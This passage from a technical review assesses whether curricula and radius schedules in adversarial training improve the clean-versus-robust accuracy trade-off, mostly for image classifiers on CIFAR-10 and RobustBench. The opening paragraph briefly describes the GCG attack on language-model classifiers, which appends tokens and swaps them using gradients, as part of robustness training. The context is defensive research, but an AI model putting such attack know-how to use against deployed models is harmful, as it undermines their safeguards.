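Language models also start from pretraining, and some of their adversarial training uses a schedule, though for a different reason. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as text classifiers, for instance to detect spam, and then trained them against an attack called GCG. It appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text and repeatedly swaps one of them, using the gradient to find swaps that raise the loss. Text has no pixel radius, so they control strength by the number of iterations, much as CAT18 does with PGD steps. In round $r$ of $R$, the attack runs for

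$$k = 8 + \frac{r}{R}(64-8)$$

iterations. Halfway through training, that is 36. Each round attacks 200 examples, adds them to a growing pool, and trains the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data, at least a fifth of them clean.

They raise the strength because a fixed attack rarely succeeds in later rounds, so training on it then adds little. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. These results are for the whole procedure and don't isolate the schedule's effect. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reuses the recipe as a baseline, with a range of 8 to 32 iterations. Its Llama-3.1-8B run covers only five of the schedule's eight rounds, so it stops at 23 iterations.

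The evidence for vision-language models is mixed. The CLIP networks gained most from Epsilon-Scheduling, which at 4/255 raised average clean accuracy for the CLIP version of ViT from 12.73% to 73.77% and average robust accuracy from 5.74% to 39.14%. But *FrameShield* (2025), which adapts a CLIP-based model to detect unusual events in video, found no significant improvement from raising the radius linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255. Training at a fixed radius may have done little damage there, because 2/255 is small and the task has only two classes. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that much CLIP fine-tuning has used a radius of just 1/255. A schedule would have similarly little damage to prevent at that radius. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trains CLIP itself with two, three and then four PGD steps, but it also enlarges the images at each stage,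 so the effect of the stronger attack is hard to isolate.

### Mixing radii instead of ordering them

A schedule uses small radii only before it reaches the target radius. Training can also mix radii throughout, much as CAT18's batch mixing combines attacks with different step counts. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the two approaches by drawing a random radius between zero and the target for each epoch. The average radius is about half the target under both the random draws and their schedule, so the main difference is the order of the radii.

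| Network and task, target 4/255 | Fixed | Random | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech | 79.97% / 57.16% | 83.45% / 55.49% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| Swin, cars | 60.20% / 29.70% | 70.90% / 35.30% | 84.70% / 43.20% |
| Swin, aircraft | 7.70% / 4.80% | 30.10% / 7.90% | 73.80% / 32.00% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, aircraft | 3.10% / 2.50% | 7.10% / 4.30% | 81.70% / 50.70% |

The order of attacks made little difference on Caltech but a very large one on the harder tasks, because a random draw can bring a strong attack in the first few epochs. This is some of the clearest evidence in this literature that order itself matters, but it applies only to pretrained, non-robust models, and the schedule also has the advantage of ending at the radius used in the test.

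Mixing has a different purpose when the aim is a single model that can operate at several points on the trade-off curve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built such a model, but they varied the weight of the adversarial loss and kept the radius at 8/255:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

For each training image, the method draws λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and also gives it to the network as an input. Small added layers turn λ into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. After training, the user can make the model more accurate or more robust by changing λ, without changing the weights.

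This failed at first because of batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features by their mean and variance. Clean and attacked images have quite different statistics, and when they shared these layers, the SVHN model's robust accuracy stayed near 62% at every λ from 0.1 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the network two sets of these layers, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. Under seven-step PGD, the SVHN model then ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy, close to the trade-off curve from separately trained models. None of their attacks was as strong as AutoAttack.

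*Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) objects that such conditioning adds computation, storage and often delay.

### One model told which radius to expect

Hou and Liu's 2026 method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), makes the radius itself the input. It encodes ε as a list of sines and cosines, and a small network turns these into a scale $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ and a shift $B(\varepsilon)$ for the features $F(x)$:

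$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. On a ResNet-18, this adds 4.6% more parameters and less than 0.1% more computation.

Training draws from five radii: 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. With $N$ non-zero radii, the probability of a clean image is

$$p = \frac{M}{M+N}$$

and the non-zero radii share the rest equally. With $N = 4$ and $M = 1$, every radius has a probability of 20%. With $M = 3$, clean images make up 43% of the draws and each other radius 14%. The bias is meant to protect clean accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, raising $M$ from 1 to 4 increased clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.91% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 43.71%, so the bias mostly moved the model along a trade-off curve. On the ResNet-18, $M = 3$ was better than $M = 1$ at both ends.

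The next table compares TCN with five separate models on CIFAR-10, each trained at the radius used to test it. TCN receives the test radius as input. PGD runs for 20 steps.

| Network, attack and training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD, separate models | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
| ResNet-18, PGD, TCN | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
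| ResNet-18, AutoAttack, separate models | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack, TCN | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |
| WideResNet, PGD, separate models | 95.37% | 88.55% | 81.91% | 68.66% | 45.09% |
| WideResNet, PGD, TCN | 94.56% | 88.49% | 82.32% | 68.87% | 46.63% |
| WideResNet, AutoAttack, separate models | 95.37% | 85.66% | 77.53% | 63.09% | 37.51% |
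| WideResNet, AutoAttack, TCN | 94.56% | 86.36% | 76.03% | 52.76% | 24.47% |

One network does about as well as five under PGD but not under AutoAttack, although Hou and Liu write that it does for every attack they tried. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, TCN is 6 points behind the separate ResNet-18 and 13 points behind the separate WideResNet. The WideResNet TCN's accuracy drops 22 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while the separate model's drops fewer than 8, which suggests that conditioning makes the gradients less useful to PGD. The separate models are weak too. Hou and Liu's separate ResNet-18 had 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 48.51% for Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18.

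TCN also takes the attack radius as an input, which the defender doesn't know in advance. With this input set to zero, the ResNet-18 TCN had 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. The safer choice is to leave the input at 8/255, which gives 87.44% clean accuracy, 69.80% under PGD at 4/255 and 45.16% at 8/255. The ordinary model trained at 8/255 had 84.07%, 65.71% and 43.10% on the same three measures, so training on a mixture of radii may help even with a fixed input, though Hou and Liu tested this setting only with PGD. Oddly, the TCN was more accurate under PGD at 4/255 with its input set to 8/255 than with the correct value, which gave 66.36%.

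A ResNet-18 trained on uniformly drawn radii, without conditioning on the radius, had 87.59% clean accuracy and 39.21% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Both figures fall between those of the models trained at fixed radii of 4/255 (88.51% and 36.57%) and 8/255 (84.07% and 43.10%).

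## Does the trade-off improve, or do models only move along it?

Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with perturbation radii drawn uniformly at random. Its clean and robust accuracy both fell between those of their models trained at fixed radii of 4/255 and 8/255. A model trained at a fixed radius of 5/255 would probably fall between them too, so mixing radii may not improve the trade-off. The same doubt applies to most results for curricula.

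### Points and curves

One model beats another outright if its clean and robust accuracy are both at least as high and at least one is strictly higher. By this standard, P-SAT beat standard adversarial training in three of its four CIFAR comparisons at 8/255, though in one of those three its robust accuracy was only 0.02 points higher. In the fourth, one method had higher clean accuracy and the other had higher robust accuracy, so neither beat the other outright.

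Such cases call for a comparison of whole trade-off curves. If a method M gives accuracies $c(s)$ and $r(s)$ at setting $s$, its curve is

$$R_M(c) = \max\{\, r(s) : c(s) \ge c \,\}$$

This is the highest robust accuracy that M achieves with a clean accuracy of at least $c$. One method is better than another over a range of clean accuracies if its curve is higher throughout that range.

Experiments measure only a few points on each trade-off curve. A straight line between two of them is a lower limit on the robust accuracy achievable between them, because a defender can reach the line by picking one of the two models at random for each image. Hou and Liu's mixed-radius model has a clean accuracy of 87.59%. At that clean accuracy, the line between their two fixed-radius models is at 37.9% robust accuracy, and the mixed-radius model is 1.3 points above it. That gap isn't enough to show an improvement,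 because real curves usually bulge above such lines. In the TRADES results given earlier, for example, the model with β = 2 is 1.5 points above the line from β = 1 to β = 5.

### Why the sum of the two accuracies misleads

Sitawarin and colleagues rank methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, though they concede that this isn't the only or the best measure. A model with 86% clean and 22% robust accuracy, close to CAT20's result on CIFAR-10, has the same sum, 108, as a model with 64% clean and 44% robust accuracy. The second model withstands twice as many attacks but misclassifies 36 ordinary images in a hundred, compared with 14 for the first.

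Which model is better depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $a$ of inputs is attacked, the expected accuracy is $(1-a)c + a\,r$. With one input in ten attacked, the first model is right 79.6% of the time and the second 62.0%. With nine in ten attacked, the figures are 28.4% and 46.0%. The sum $c + r$ ranks models correctly only for $a = \tfrac12$, and few applications would match that.

The sum of clean and robust accuracy can also be higher for a model with almost no robustness. On Imagenette at a radius of 24/255, Sitawarin and colleagues measured 68.50% clean and 1.90% robust accuracy for TRADES, and 42.55% and 21.05% for standard adversarial training. TRADES has the higher sum, 70.40 compared with 63.60, although it misclassifies almost every image under attack.

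A single method can raise the sum of its clean and robust accuracy without improving the trade-off between them. In the TRADES results, the sum is 117.8 at β = 0.1, 131.7 at β = 1, 133.4 at β = 2 and 132.4 at β = 5. It peaks where gaining one more point of clean accuracy loses exactly one point of robust accuracy. A curriculum that only shifts a model towards that peak will appear to have improved the trade-off.

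### Buying clean accuracy without a curriculum

Anyone who trains a robust model can trade robustness for clean accuracy by lowering the radius or the weight β in TRADES. The price varies along the curve:

| Change, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy gained | Robust accuracy lost | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| β from 5 to 2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| β from 2 to 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
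| β from 1 to 0.1 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 4.2 |
| Radius from 8/255 to 4/255 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

All four rows test robustness with PGD at about 8/255. A curriculum that loses more robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy gained than these rows do is worse than simply tuning a setting. DAT clearly fails this comparison in its re-test on the wide CIFAR-10 network, where it lost more than four points of robust accuracy for half a point of clean accuracy. P-SAT on the small network lost only 0.2 points per point gained, less than any row in the table. That is encouraging, but the network and the attack were different, and the loss per point gained might be just as low near the robust end of P-SAT's own baseline curve.

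The control matters most for methods such as IAAT, DAAT and PART, which never apply the full attack to some images. Their average attack is still weaker at the end of training, and a weaker attack is known to raise clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues ran this control for IAAT, but only with PGD. Few later papers have run it, and repeating it with AutoAttack would be more informative.

### Early stopping

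The baseline may also be too weak. Rice and colleagues trained networks with ordinary PGD and recorded clean and robust accuracy at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy and at the end of training. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. The perturbation radius is 8/255, except for ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

| Data and training | Best epoch: clean / robust | End of training: clean / robust |
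|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 89.8% / 61.0% | 90.0% / 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 86.1% / 56.8% | 86.6% / 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.1% / 55.0% | 85.0% / 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 52.7% / 28.1% | 54.1% / 21.4% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.0% / 37.3% | 49.5% / 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, stopping standard training at the right moment raises robust accuracy by 8.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. No curriculum in the literature has gained as much robust accuracy over a well-trained baseline with so small a loss of clean accuracy. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

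The important comparison is with TRADES, whose published robust accuracy of 56.6% had looked like a large advance over standard adversarial training. With the same network and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped standard model reached 57.7%. It also beat TRADES under their slightly stronger attack, as the second and third rows of the table show. The TRADES results also relied on early stopping, though it was not described that way. The public code ends training one epoch after the learning rate first drops, which was the best epoch in Rice and colleagues' reproduction. When they trained TRADES for longer, it lost robustness in much the same way.

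"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" concluded that early stopping matches virtually all of the gains then claimed for newer algorithms. Its tests used PGD, though, and under AutoAttack TRADES usually keeps a lead of about a point over a good standard baseline. But a gain of several points over a model trained to the last epoch could come entirely from avoiding robust overfitting. Curricula are especially open to this objection because they postpone the full-strength attacks.

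Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy can inflate the reported result, though the effect was small here. Rice and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 53.1% robust accuracy when they chose the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images, and 53.3% when they chose it using the test set.

They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting. Penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images did not improve significantly on early stopping alone. The only method that did was adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

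### How much the training settings matter

Published baselines for the same experiment differ by more than most claimed gains. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.63% in the PART paper, 43.66% in the DAAT paper, 44.63% in Gowda et al., 48.51% in Pang et al. and 48.81% in the ADR paper. Clean accuracy ranges only from 82.5% to 84.7%, so the more robust baselines lose very little clean accuracy.

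The choice of when to stop training could account for most of the spread. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, measured 47.88% adversarial accuracy for such a network at its best epoch and 41.07% at its last. Random erasing, which blanks out a patch of each training image, raised the last figure to 45.52% but left the best nearly unchanged at 47.55%. It reduced overfitting without raising the peak, as Rice and colleagues had found with a nearly identical technique. Combining erasing with a squared error on the raw class scores, in place of the cross-entropy loss, raised the best figure to 49.75%. Liu then combined a rescaled version of this loss with erasing, averaged weights and a learning rate that rises and then falls, keeping the attack at full strength throughout training. Liu reports about 85.3% clean and 52.3% adversarial accuracy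 for this combination, with no extra images.

Changing the learning rate alone can move robust accuracy by five points. In Rice and colleagues' tests on a PreActResNet-18, the best epoch had 53.3% robust accuracy with the usual starting rate of 0.1 and 49.0% with 0.5. Changing the rate used after the first drop from 0.01 to 0.006 gave 54.0%, while raising it to 0.05 gave 50.7%. Several schedules that reduce the rate gradually all had a lower peak than a single sudden drop. The results don't include clean accuracies, so some of these differences may reflect movement along the trade-off.

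Weight decay has an even larger effect, seven points in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so a fair baseline needs a search over weight-decay values. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) tries 17 values for its standard baseline, from 0.00005 to 0.005, each about a third larger than the one before, and holds out a tenth of the training images for early stopping. Many papers on curricula tune the schedule of the new method but take the baseline's settings from earlier work. Teymourian and colleagues partly reverse this for one-step training by keeping one set of values for their own method on all datasets and using the best published configuration of each rival.

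Chance can also produce small differences in accuracy between models. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of them, the choice of test images alone gives the difference in their accuracies a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. Different random seeds in training add to this. Some papers, including those on PART and ISEAT, average three runs, but many curriculum results come from one. The "±" figures in Rice and colleagues' tables show variation over the last five epochs of a run, not variation between runs.

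### Equal computing time

*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) reports that training with a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Each attack step needs one pass forwards and backwards through the network, and the weight update needs another. A curriculum that averages five steps instead of ten therefore needs six passes per update instead of eleven, so it could make nearly twice as many updates with the same computation. H-SAT, by contrast, takes 50% longer than standard training, so it should be compared with a standard model given 50% more computing time, perhaps in the form of a wider network.

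Speed alone is no longer a strong reason to use a curriculum. Hou and colleagues noticed that a network's internal values barely change between late attack steps, so they recompute a layer only when its input has changed by more than a threshold. Adversarial training with this method performed about as well using 30% of the original computation, with no change to the order or strength of the attacks.

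### Data, size and averaging

The next table compares the gains from curricula and per-example attacks with those from other changes, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, or with a stronger attack where RobustBench lists one. The rows on extra images and network size come from the RobustBench leaderboard, and each compares models from a single paper.

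| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 → WideResNet-70-16, with 1 million generated images | 83.53% → 88.54% | 56.66% → 64.20% |
| Averaged weights, ResNet-18 | 82.52% → 83.71% | 48.81% → 49.93% |
| P-SAT instead of standard training, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.18% → 86.84% | 49.72% → 50.75% |
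| DAAT added to TRADES, ResNet-18 | 81.98% → 83.55% | 49.22% → 49.83% |
| Friendly attacks added to TRADES, WideResNet-28-5 | 82.59% → 84.23% | 50.63% → 50.70% |

Every row shows a gain in both clean and robust accuracy, but more images and larger networks add five to nine points to each, while the curricula and per-example attacks add at most 1.6. Averaging the weights over the course of training does about as well as any of the curricula or per-example attacks and adds almost no computation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because extra images and larger networks take far more computing time. It still shows that the trade-off can improve substantially, and that ordering the attacks has so far improved it little.

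Since about 2021, most of the extra images have come from generative models. One leaderboard entry, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 1 million generated images, has 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. A later entry with the same architecture and 20 million generated images has 92.44% and 67.31%, but it also used a better generator.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examines how far this can go. It trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted the resulting loss with

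$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $E$ are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. $E$ is what remains with an unlimited network and unlimited data. For good generated images, the fit implies that $N$ and $D$ should grow at nearly the same rate. A hundredfold increase in computation would go into a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large.

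The earlier record holder was too large by this rule. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the larger one. Dividing the computation better therefore raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, roughly what P-SAT gained on its wide network, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.14 points. A model trained only on generated images reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, beating the earlier record on both measures.

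The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% as scale increases, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading model used. The study therefore calls for more efficient training algorithms, which leaves a possible role for curricula. Because it fixes the TRADES weight at β = 5 and fits a loss that blends clean and adversarial performance, it follows only one point on the trade-off curve as scale increases.

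On ImageNet, too, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits larger networks with impressive results.

### Combining a clean and a robust classifier

A defender can also leave both kinds of training alone and combine their products. Let $g(x)$ be the class probabilities from an accurate but fragile network and $h(x)$ those from a robust one. The simplest combination is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

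In the worst case, an attack makes $g$ completely certain of a wrong class $j$. The combination still gives the true class $y$ if

$$h_y - h_j > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

for every wrong class. With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a lead of 0.25. Where its lead is larger, the fragile network can't overrule it, and where it is smaller, the fragile network may decide. This helps on clean images that leave the robust network unsure. It hurts on attacked images that the robust network gets right by a narrow margin.

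Two systems on RobustBench use more elaborate versions of this idea. MixedNUTS transforms the outputs before mixing them, and adaptive smoothing adds a small network that helps set the mixture. The table compares them with a single WideResNet-70-16, using figures from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. All three use 50 million generated images to train the robust part.

| System | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100: clean / robust |
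|---|---|---|
| Single robust network | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% / 68.06% | 85.21% / 38.72% |

Neither system beats the single network on both clean and robust accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy, or 0.1 points lost per point gained. That is half the rate at which P-SAT loses robustness on the small CIFAR-10 network, and the gain in clean accuracy is more than twice as large. However, every prediction requires two large networks.

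### What the leading recipes use

In April 2026, the model from the scaling study still led the CIFAR-10 list of RobustBench, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training recipe has no curriculum and no per-example attacks. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, every image gets ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and the TRADES weight stays at 5. The recipe does include some mild smoothing through softened labels ($s = 0.1$), the smooth SiLU activation, and averaged weights. The other four models in the top five use the same recipe, an earlier version of it, or a modified version of the network.

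The second entry shows why the list ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. It is the leader's trained network with an added operation that removes small variations in the internal features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would be a record, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers it to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench invites such adapted attacks to keep new defences from being fitted to AutoAttack.

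The highest-placed method that treats training images individually appears to be DyART, in 18th place with 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. It enlarges the margins of correctly classified images with the loss $\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}$, where $R$ is the image's distance to the decision boundary, and leaves out images whose margins exceed a set limit. The gradient of this loss with respect to $R$ is proportional in size to $e^{-\alpha R}$, so with α = 0.5 per brightness level, it is about seven times larger for an image with a margin of 2 levels than for one with a margin of 6. DyART matches the leader's clean accuracy with a much smaller network, but its robust accuracy is ten points lower. Its clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.4 points lower than those of a TRADES-style entry that uses the same WideResNet-28-10 and twice as many generated images.

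DyART's results also come from several techniques combined. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, point out that it was trained with averaged weights and 10 million generated images. They left out both to isolate the loss, then added DyART's components one by one to a simpler margin method. One of these components is an initial period of clean training, which is a crude curriculum. Most methods in this field have never been tested component by component.

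Without extra or generated images, schedules do better. These entries all use a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. LAS-AT learns its attack settings during training.

| Entry on RobustBench | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' standard training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| P-SAT | 86.84% | 50.72% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% |
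| LAS-AT | 84.98% | 56.26% |
| A recipe built around data augmentation | 88.71% | 57.81% |
| Large-radius training with a radius schedule | 85.32% | 58.04% |

The most robust entry increases its perturbation radius during training, but the method has several other parts. P-SAT and friendly training are five to seven points less robust, and the augmentation recipe has higher clean and robust accuracy than either. The leaderboard compares complete recipes from different years, so it can't show what a curriculum would add to a modern one. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, P-SAT's wide network has 62.82% clean and 24.57% robust accuracy, compared with 68.75% and 31.85% for the augmentation recipe on the same architecture.

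### The missing comparisons

No published experiment seems to compare a curriculum with standard training or TRADES across the whole trade-off curve, under AutoAttack, with equal compute and equal tuning effort. With a ResNet-18, five values of β, three random seeds and two methods would make 30 training runs. These would take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the leading model. Each method would need its own search over learning rate and weight decay, with the epoch chosen on a held-out set. The per-example methods would also need to be compared with a baseline that uses a smaller fixed radius.

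Testing curricula with abundant generated images would be just as useful. In the scaling runs, the networks saw almost every image only once, which leaves little opportunity for robust overfitting. The gain from curricula should disappear in that setting if it comes mainly from delaying overfitting, but some should remain if curricula help training find better weights. Even one point would be valuable, because the next point otherwise requires a much larger budget. The leading recipe uses a fixed attack, but its developers list no experiment that replaced it with a curriculum, so their choice doesn't show whether a curriculum would help.
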